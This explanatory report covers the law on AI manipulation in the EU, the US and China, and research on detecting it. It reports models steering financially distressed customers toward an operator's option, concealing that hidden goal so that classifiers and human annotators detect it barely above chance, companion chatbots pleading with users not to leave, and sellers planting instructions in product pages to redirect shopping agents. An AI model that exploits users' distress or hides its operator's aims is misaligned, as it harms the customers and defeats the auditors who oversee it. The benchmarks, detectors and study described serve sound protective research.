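Some European laws ban techniques of influence, some apply only if there is harm, and others regulate how a product works, regardless of its effect on a particular user. An operator may therefore be breaking several laws if its assistant takes a secret commission and never mentions floods, while a companion app that sends messages begging its user not to leave may not be breaking any.

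### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

The ban applies only to AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The ban could therefore cover an assistant that learned in training to leave out the flood exclusion.

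The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so an open guilt trip isn't automatically exempt.

The technique must have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The word "objective" suggests that a failed attempt can meet this condition. The wording closely follows the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so courts have long experience applying a similar test to shops and advertisers.

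The distortion must also lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Experiments can show this for a group but not for an individual. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book after talking with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. If the chatbot put nobody off a sponsored book, about 63% of the chatbot users who chose one would not have done so with the search page ((61.2 − 22.4) ÷ 61.2). A regulator with access to a company's tests could make the same calculation, but a single customer who complains will find it hard to prove that the chatbot changed their decision.

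Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques, and only physical or psychological harm. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques and removed the restriction on the type of harm. Recital 29 mentions financial interests as well as health, which matters for a homeowner with the wrong policy, whose loss would be financial.

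Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

### Guidelines, penalties and amendments

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) first appeared on 4 February, and a later version is dated 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may interpret the Article differently.

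A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Prominent cases so far have used other laws. The Australian regulator's case against Microsoft and the American states' suits against OpenAI rest on consumer protection law.

The EU reopened the AI Act in 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Spain proposed adding another banned practice to Article 5. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the package, and Germany was still examining the idea. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the political agreement on the package reset the timetable for "high-risk" systems, which the Act permits under strict conditions. The ban on manipulation was already in force when the agreement was reached.

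### Policy A and a companion's goodbye

The table shows how Article 5(1)(a) might apply to two hypothetical cases. In the first, the operator has told the insurance assistant to favour policy A, and the assistant praises A truthfully without mentioning floods. In the second, a companion app answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found.

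| Condition | Assistant omits the flood exclusion | Companion pleads with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably, as deception | Arguably, as open manipulation |
| Impaired ability to decide | Yes, because the owner lacks the decisive fact | Only if the user believes the plea or cannot resist it |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Yes, if the owner would have bought C | Often, but the decision may be to stay for another minute |
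| Significant harm | Depends on the risk of a flood | Unlikely in one evening, possible over months |

In the insurance case, harm is the hardest condition to assess. If the house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the chance of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Even if a flood would cause €80,000 of damage, it isn't obvious that a 10% chance makes that harm "reasonably likely".

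If 10,000 owners of similar houses follow the same advice, however, about 100 will suffer a flood in an average year and lose €8 million in total. The Article mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that significant harm is almost certain. That reading seems better for a system that gives the same advice to thousands of people. Otherwise, an operator could escape the ban because each customer was unlikely to suffer a flood.

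The companion's plea would probably be legal under this Article, because a user who stays for another minute loses very little. The case for a violation is stronger if the pleas keep someone awake every night for months, or if the companion threatens to kill itself, as one did in Chen and Hiniker's interviews.

Article 5(1)(b) could help a 14-year-old user, because it lists age as a vulnerability. A lonely adult would find it harder to rely on, since loneliness is not listed and fits the phrase "specific social situation" only on a broad reading.

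### Is the ban too narrow?

Academic critics have complained since the drafting stage that Article 5 contains unclear terms, such as "subliminal". A word that flashes on a screen too quickly to read is subliminal. A ranked list of restaurants is visible, so it isn't subliminal in that sense, but the user may not know why those restaurants are at the top. If being unaware of the reason is enough, almost every personalised feed uses subliminal techniques, but if the stimulus itself must be invisible, hardly any online system does. Adding "manipulative or deceptive" to the ban reduced this problem, but it also made the ban depend on the meaning of "manipulative", which philosophers have failed to define.

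A more fundamental objection is that requiring significant harm fits poorly with the purpose of the bans. According to Bundesnetzagentur's guide, they protect individual autonomy and aim to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". In the terms of El-Sayed and colleagues, the Act protects people against process harm only when outcome harm is also present or likely. For example, an assistant that tricks someone into buying a policy that suits them has not broken Article 5.

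There is still a good case for a harm threshold. Article 5 is a complete ban with the Act's highest fines, and manipulation has no agreed definition and many trivial forms. Without the threshold, a company whose chatbot says "You're leaving already?" might face the same penalty as one whose chatbot persuades people to hand over their savings. Companies would have to guess which ordinary sales techniques a regulator might object to. Keeping the heaviest penalties for serious cases is reasonable if consumer law deals with the rest, though it is less certain that it does.

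### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban has no harm threshold, and it is very close to a general right not to be manipulated by a website.

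The Article's exceptions remove much of its force. It applies only to online platforms, and it leaves out practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An online platform is, roughly, a service that stores what its users post and shows it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. An insurer's own chatbot doesn't do that, and neither does a companion app in a private conversation, although an app where users publish characters for others may be a platform in part.

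The exception for practices under the Directive matters even more, because the Directive covers most attempts by traders to influence a consumer's purchase. Hiding an important fact may count as a misleading omission, and exerting undue pressure may count as an aggressive practice. The homeowner has some protection, but under a law written before smartphones were common.

### The Digital Fairness Act

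On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states, and adding new rules for digital markets. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026, COM(2026) 1100) describes the existing framework as "conceived in a market that pre-dated the data and attention economy". A review of the years 2017 to 2023 had found the old principles still useful but identified gaps and legal uncertainty.

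The Act is still only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions and can change any part of it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, gives 2030 as the latest date for the whole Act to become binding.

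Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles the DSA's, but the ban would cover every business that deals with consumers online, including an insurer with a chatbot. It would apply even without significant harm. The proposal does not settle the philosophical question of what manipulation is, and courts would have to decide when a sentence in a chat counts as part of how a company runs its interface.

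An annex to the proposed Digital Fairness Act would list practices that are unfair in all circumstances, making familiar cases easier to judge. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) counts 62 entries, ten of which are dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse.

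Such a list spares regulators from proving the effect of each design. It works less well against a chatbot that writes a new sentence for every user. The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without a new law, but it would still have to describe each pattern in general terms. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and want it to cover the whole list instead of only the digital part.

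Under a related enforcement reform, the Commission could investigate certain large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For other cross-border cases, national law would have to allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### Addictive design and vulnerable users

The proposal defines a consumer's decisions broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, so a companion app company whose chatbot talked a user out of leaving could no longer argue that the user bought nothing. The plea "I need you!" could break Article 10 even if the user stayed for only a minute. The blacklist also bans repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which a single plea at least resembles.

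Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that this leaves the work to the same people the features are designed to keep using the service. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to let people opt in.

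She compares the likely result to cookie banners, which annoyed so many people that companies could use the annoyance as an argument against privacy law. The comparison is fair, because most of the people harmed by a feature that is on by default will probably leave it on. She also warns that companies might use the off switch as a defence, and asks the legislators to make clear that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even when users can disable it.

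*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief written before the proposal, traces manipulative and addictive designs to business models that depend on engagement. An off switch doesn't change those incentives. A company that still earns more when people stay longer has a reason to make the switch hard to find and to look for another feature that works as well. But the proposal separately bans designs that undermine compliance with its digital rules, which should catch the crudest attempts to get around them.

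The experts disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable people. When a practice targets vulnerable consumers, regulators can judge it by its effect on them rather than on an average consumer. The new test includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve, because the test covers vulnerability that comes from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal finds it too narrow, since ordinary exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how people respond to pressure. She has the stronger argument on companion apps, because loneliness may make it much easier to keep a user talking even if a court would not consider it grave enough to "impair" their judgement.

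The proposal leaves a similar gap in advertising. It would ban all traders from using profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, as the DSA already does for online platforms. Selling advertisers access to insecure 14-year-olds would clearly be illegal. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposal's article on advertising lacks the broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured. Insecure adults would have to rely on the general rules. For children, a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would add age restrictions and safety requirements, including for AI chatbots, as Morrison Foerster reported in November.

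### Three levels of autonomy for purchasing agents

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that can make contracts for its user. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that they would cover a shop's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. When someone first used such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

1. The user confirms every contract the agent proposes.
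2. The user confirms only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
3. The agent makes contracts without asking.

The user could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give key information, including the price and the seller's identity. Users would keep their consumer rights even if they had let the agent act alone. Article 27 would reduce the information duties when software acts for both the buyer and the seller.

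Under all three settings, the agent would also have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest with the seller, and get the user's confirmation. For example, an agent allowed to spend up to €100 on headphones could buy a pair within that limit by itself if the seller paid its provider nothing, but it would have to ask the user first if the provider earned a commission. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, hopes this will prevent agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš. The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so his praise for this part of the proposal is not entirely independent.

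The rule improves on a label because it gives users a chance to refuse and gives providers that take no commissions a commercial advantage. But users would still confirm a purchase after seeing only what the agent chose to show them. The labels in the e-book experiment had a weak effect, which suggests that disclosure alone may not help much. If the rule also required the agent to show the best commission-free alternative, users would have something to compare the purchase with. Another problem is that if most sellers paid commissions, users would see so many requests that they might approve them without reading.

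Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, which in EU consumer law normally include insurance. The new rule on commissions therefore wouldn't apply to an agent that bought home insurance, although a mistake could cost its user far more than a bad pair of headphones. The EU's older Insurance Distribution Directive partly fills this gap by requiring intermediaries to act in customers' best interests and to disclose whether they earn a commission. The directive doesn't give homeowners three settings to choose from, but an operator that concealed its commission would probably be breaking it.

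The proposal also does little about sellers who deceive AI agents. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but does not give their agents equivalent protection. A seller might hide instructions in a product page that make an agent buy the product. Existing rules also leave it unclear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and many assume that a person is reading a screen. The sentences that Buecheler and colleagues tested would be an even harder case, because a claim like "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" may be true.

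Busch proposes changing the subscription rules so that a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed at the end of the trial. A company could avoid this requirement by charging one euro for the trial.

### The United States

The United States has no federal ban on manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a much older law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to mislead anyone.

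A secret commission fits the FTC's deception test well. The unfairness test is easier to meet than the AI Act's standard for some harms and harder for others. Under long-standing FTC policy, a small injury to each of a large number of people can be substantial, so an agent that overcharged a million users by $5 each would meet that requirement. But emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the policy, so a chatbot's attempt to make users feel guilty for leaving is hard to challenge unless it misleads them or costs them money.

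The FTC has used its powers mostly against dark patterns in sales. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's allegations about how it enrolled people in Prime and made it hard to cancel. That same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

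States have passed narrower laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

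An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement, so the final law doesn't forbid a chatbot to plead with a teenager who tries to take a break, though it does require the chatbot to remind them to take one. The reminder that the chatbot isn't human would probably have little effect on users who are already attached.

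New York requires similar reminders for adults too. Utah restricts advertising by mental health chatbots and bars them from targeting ads based on what users tell them. Texas bans AI systems that intentionally aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. This intent requirement makes the ban far narrower than Article 5 of the AI Act. It would not cover a chatbot that learned to encourage drug use because some users rewarded it, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, unless somebody had intended that result.

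In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had obtained against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that, under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling makes it harder for a shop to block agents that might find a better offer elsewhere, but it does not require those agents to act in their users' interests.

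### China's draft rules for human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China took a more direct approach in draft rules it published for comment in December 2025. The rules cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft almost explicitly regulates how an AI companion handles goodbyes, though the final wording may differ.

The draft would require providers of emotional companionship to make it easy to leave and would bar them from obstructing users who wanted to do so. If a user asked to stop by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service would have to end promptly. After two hours of continuous use, it would have to remind the user to take a break. The draft would also forbid providers to use "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, or to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically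 or making them addicted.

A rule about letting users leave a conversation is much easier to enforce than a ban on emotional traps. An inspector can type "goodbye" 200 times, as in the farewell audit, and count the replies that try to keep the user there, without having to decide whether the user felt guilty or was harmed. But the draft also contains broad restrictions on political and other content, and it would have providers monitor users' emotional states and dependence. Knowing when users are most dependent would help a company protect them, but it would also help the company exploit them.

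### Technique, harm and design

Rules about technique most directly address what is wrong with manipulation, but they depend on a disputed concept and on evidence about a conversation, which only the company might have. A harm requirement excludes trivial cases but also many serious intrusions on autonomy. Design rules are the easiest to check but also the easiest to evade, because a company can use a design that isn't on the list. The table shows the main emphasis of each law and how it would probably apply to the two test cases.

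| Law | Status | Main emphasis | Secret commission on policy A | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Technique and harm | Illegal if significant harm is likely enough | Probably legal, unless serious harm builds up |
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Design | Outside it, since the assistant is not a platform | Mostly outside it |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal | Technique and design | Probably illegal | Possibly illegal |
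| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposal | Design | Outside it, since insurance is a financial service | Outside it |
| FTC's powers | In force | Deception, or harm | Probably illegal | Probably legal, unless it misleads or costs money |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Design | Outside it | Legal |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Technique and design | Possibly illegal, if the service is human-like | Probably illegal |

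## Detecting manipulation and designing against it

Regulators have to find manipulation before they can apply these laws to a chatbot. Researchers look for it by giving models standard tests, training software to label messages, and asking people to read transcripts. These methods work best when a message contains something visibly wrong. They are much less effective when the manipulation lies in what is left out, as when an insurance assistant praises policy A truthfully but never mentions floods.

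### From DarkBench to CogManip

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It tested 14 models on 660 prompts written to provoke dark patterns, and three language models judged the replies.

| Category | What counted | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
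| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Writing misinformation or advice for committing crimes | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Because the prompts were designed to elicit this behavior, these figures don't measure how often it occurred in ordinary use. The judges weren't entirely neutral, since the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did.

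*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, which uses conversations of up to 15 turns instead of single prompts. The researchers gave eight models 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and had GPT-4o play the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks but relied heavily on unethical tactics in the ones it accepted. Comparing the models' tactics isn't quite fair, because each model was scored only on the tasks it had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge.

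*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, covers 13 models and 1,000 scenarios, including consumer advice and life planning. Each model received a private objective and talked with a simulated user for four turns. A judge rated 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. The four models that averaged more than 30 were DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, which suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying a fact. Obscuring facts and flattering the user were much more common.

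A company shouldn't rely on any one of these scores. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasion and manipulation on the same 15 models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and about 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

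Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses to play a con artist scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, so the scores mix ability with willingness. A model that scored zero because it refused may still be very persuasive if someone gets around the refusal. Results also depend on the instructions. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the highest rates of manipulation appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted it, and such permission is unusual in real products.

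### Why a benchmark needs people

None of these tests showed a real person changing their mind. In CogManip, the user's resistance fell sharply as manipulation scores rose, but the user was simulated by GPT-4o, which may give in to arguments that people would ignore, or resist arguments that would persuade them.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't measure successful manipulation, because success depends on how a person responds. Simulated users can also distort the count of manipulative messages. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real participants, probably because the two groups behaved differently. In the human experiments, more cues didn't reliably change more minds.

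Benchmarks are still worth running because they are cheap, developers can use them before releasing a model, and they can include scams that ethics committees would not let researchers try on people.

### Detecting a hidden sales goal

An outside auditor usually sees only the conversation, not the operator's instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much the conversation reveals. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options and asked each of 15 models which option it recommended. Then they told each model to get the customer to choose the other option.

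In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it strongly suggested the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

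The researchers then trained classifiers (programs that label text) to distinguish this exploitation from ordinary sales talk. The best was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. Guessing would have scored 50%, and general-purpose models without this training scored at most 62%. The trained classifiers missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because kind replies to someone in distress mention the distress, as exploitative ones do.

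At this level of accuracy, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a detector catches 80% of exploitative messages and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If an operator sends 1,000 messages and 90 are exploitative, the detector flags 72 of those and 182 harmless ones, so most of its alarms are false. It would still help an auditor decide which operators to investigate. It would flag 25.4% of this operator's messages, compared with 20% for an operator that sent no exploitative messages. Over 10,000 messages from each, that difference would be unmistakable if the detector's error rates were the same for both.

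It is harder to establish that an operator is responsible. When the researchers told the assistants to hide the goal, the classifiers did little better than chance at detecting whether there was one. Two human annotators who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the classifiers on examples of concealment helped considerably, but less so when the operator hid the goal in a new way.

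Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up. This seems more promising than inferring the goals from the assistant's prose, provided that someone can compare the register with the assistant's actual instructions. But the register wouldn't reveal a goal that the assistant had learned in training.

### Why labels disagree

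Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and people disagree about the labels. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 10% of messages manipulative and agree on 90% of all messages. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

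Real annotators can do about as badly. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled tactics and hidden incentives in 100 chatbot replies, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. Narrower questions produce better agreement. Jiang and colleagues' annotators reached 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the operator's option and 0.69 on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed.

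Some of the disagreement arises because the definition of manipulation is disputed, and some because the same reply can be manipulative in one context and not in another. Jiang and colleagues replaced customers' disclosures with their opposites, so that "money is extremely tight" became "money is not an issue". This changed whether 4,226 replies counted as exploitative, although their wording stayed the same. A detector given only these replies could do no better than chance, but one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

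A detector that read the insurance assistant's whole conversation would still need to know that policy A excludes floods, that policy C covers them and that the house stands by a river. An auditor could learn more by asking the assistant about the same policies on behalf of imaginary customers and checking when it mentions floods.

### DISARM

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether users can protect themselves if an interface points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM interface shows a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlights the suspicious phrase and explains the tactic and the aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation.

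In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical.

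This is a large effect, but the study tested the interface under ideal conditions. No classifier was good enough, so the tags came from a plan in which the chatbot chose its tactics before writing each reply, which a real manipulator won't supply. The study also had no honest chatbot, so it doesn't show whether false alarms would put people off good advice. Participants received the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the simple notice might have caused most of the effect.

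### Noticing influence and resisting it

People can recognise influence and still give in to it. DISARM lowered participants' rating of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. About 40% of participants' messages contained no resistance. Participants argued with the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives, and only eight of 1,927 messages ordered it to stop manipulating them.

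The table compares DISARM with three simpler measures from the experiments described earlier.

| What users were given | Did they notice or trust less? | Did the influence weaken? |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying that a flattering reply came from an AI | Trust fell | Not noticeably |
| A warning about a biased writing assistant | The warning told them directly | It didn't prevent the shift in attitudes |
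| A warning and "Sponsored" labels on books | The detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant |
| DISARM | Users rated the advice as more biased | Belief shift fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |

DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to particular phrases and explained their purpose. A label saying that an AI wrote a message gives the reader no reason to reject any of its arguments. The outcomes also differ, since readers who noticed that a book was sponsored could sensibly choose it anyway, while DISARM's users had good reason to reject advice with a harmful aim.

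Advance warnings can help. A meta-analysis cited in the DISARM study found that forewarning people, or otherwise preparing them for an argument, reduced persuasion by around 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. But the study also cites research in which disclosure backfired, and people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning they had reason to distrust it. Refusing a human adviser may feel like an accusation. Users of companion apps might feel something similar, since they often say goodbye politely to a chatbot that has just tried to manipulate them.

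### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its "red lines" is that the company will not allow anyone to use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The company also promises never to use standing instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products.

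These promises are weaker when another company builds an assistant on OpenAI's models, because the rules on objectivity are defaults that the company can override with explicit instructions. The red line on manipulation still applies, but a company that told its assistant to recommend policy A would probably consider that marketing rather than manipulation.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not use it against them, for example by having it create false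 urgency.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets a threshold for dangerous capability. Roughly, a model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues published the test protocols and materials, so outsiders can repeat the experiments. The company's conclusion is harder to check, because a change in how people divide an imaginary investment doesn't translate directly into severe harm.

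Outsiders can also read and reuse the Model Spec, and in 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests based on it. But outsiders can't see which rewards OpenAI uses in training, so they can't verify the promise about revenue. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Written rules achieve little if nobody tests whether a model follows them before its release, as happened with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

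Jiang and colleagues provide a partial outside check, although they tested no Claude models. GPT-4.1 mini pushed the operator's goal in 67% of replies, but GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did, so OpenAI's models seem to have improved greatly. The three Gemini models followed an openly stated goal in 86% to 91% of replies. The goal increased Gemini 3.6 Flash's exploitation of customers by about 20 percentage points more when they disclosed distress or money trouble than when they said the opposite. These results don't contradict DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro, since a model can mislead customers about refunds and remain far below a threshold for severe harm.

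### Designs that preserve choice

Developers can also design products so that users depend less on spotting manipulation. An assistant could show the options it rejected and say why it rejected them. For the homeowner, a table of policies A, B and C with a column for flood cover would reveal the most important omission. The best evidence for this design is the experiment in which asking for a table cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold. A product could show such a table by default, so that users wouldn't need to know to ask for one. But the assistant also chooses the columns, and a table that compared only price and speed of payment would still favour A.

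A companion app that respects users' freedom of choice would answer "goodbye" without trying to stop them from leaving, as Flourish did in the farewell audit. When manipulation is severe or persistent, the DISARM paper recommends going further and helping users start a new conversation, switch to another system or ask a person. Its experiment couldn't test this because participants had to send at least seven messages.

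Neutral defaults are harder to design because every list has a first item. A purchasing agent could compare the products several times, in a different random order each time, so that a preference for the top row wouldn't always favour the same seller. Shuffling wouldn't correct a bias created by commissions, however. The agent could also leave an existing subscription unchanged unless the user approved the new price.

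Users could set limits on an agent before it starts, such as forbidding purchases above €100, excluding sellers that pay commissions, or requiring flood cover. This is promising because the models in the mock shop nearly always followed explicit requirements, but users have to know which requirements to set.

### Friction, effort and paternalism

Protective designs can annoy users. In early interviews for DISARM, participants rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, and some found it overwhelming. The researchers replaced it with a short summary that users could open when they wanted. They kept one compulsory notice and left later explanations optional. This compromise is reasonable because people also get used to repeated warnings and stop reading them. Products could save interruptions for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. An extra question is worthwhile before someone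 buys a year's insurance, since a poor choice could leave them uninsured against a flood, but the same question before every toothpaste purchase would soon become a nuisance.

A more serious objection is that transparency leaves the work to the user. DISARM's users had to read the tags, reconsider the advice and argue with a chatbot that could keep arguing indefinitely. The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. They argue that a system should respond when users resist, for instance by dropping its hidden aim or presenting the other side. A company that can detect manipulation reliably enough to tag it should usually block the message instead. Tags make more sense when an independent browser extension monitors an assistant that it can't change.

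But a system that blocks messages for users' own good may be paternalistic. Someone may want a chatbot to nag them about exercise, or enjoy a jealous character in a romance. OpenAI makes a similar argument for having its models follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society. Otherwise, it says, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Even a tag can influence users. If a detector wrongly labels an honest argument as manipulative, it steers the user away from a good reason, and a company could use such labels against its competitors.

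The objection is strongest when a system overrules a choice that the user understands. It has little force against telling the homeowner about a commission or putting policy C back on the list, because the homeowner can still buy A. Limits that users set themselves also avoid most of the problem, but Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food, may change her mind on Friday evening. The assistant could then remind her of her earlier wish and ask her to confirm the new one, which would take a few seconds and leave the decision to her.
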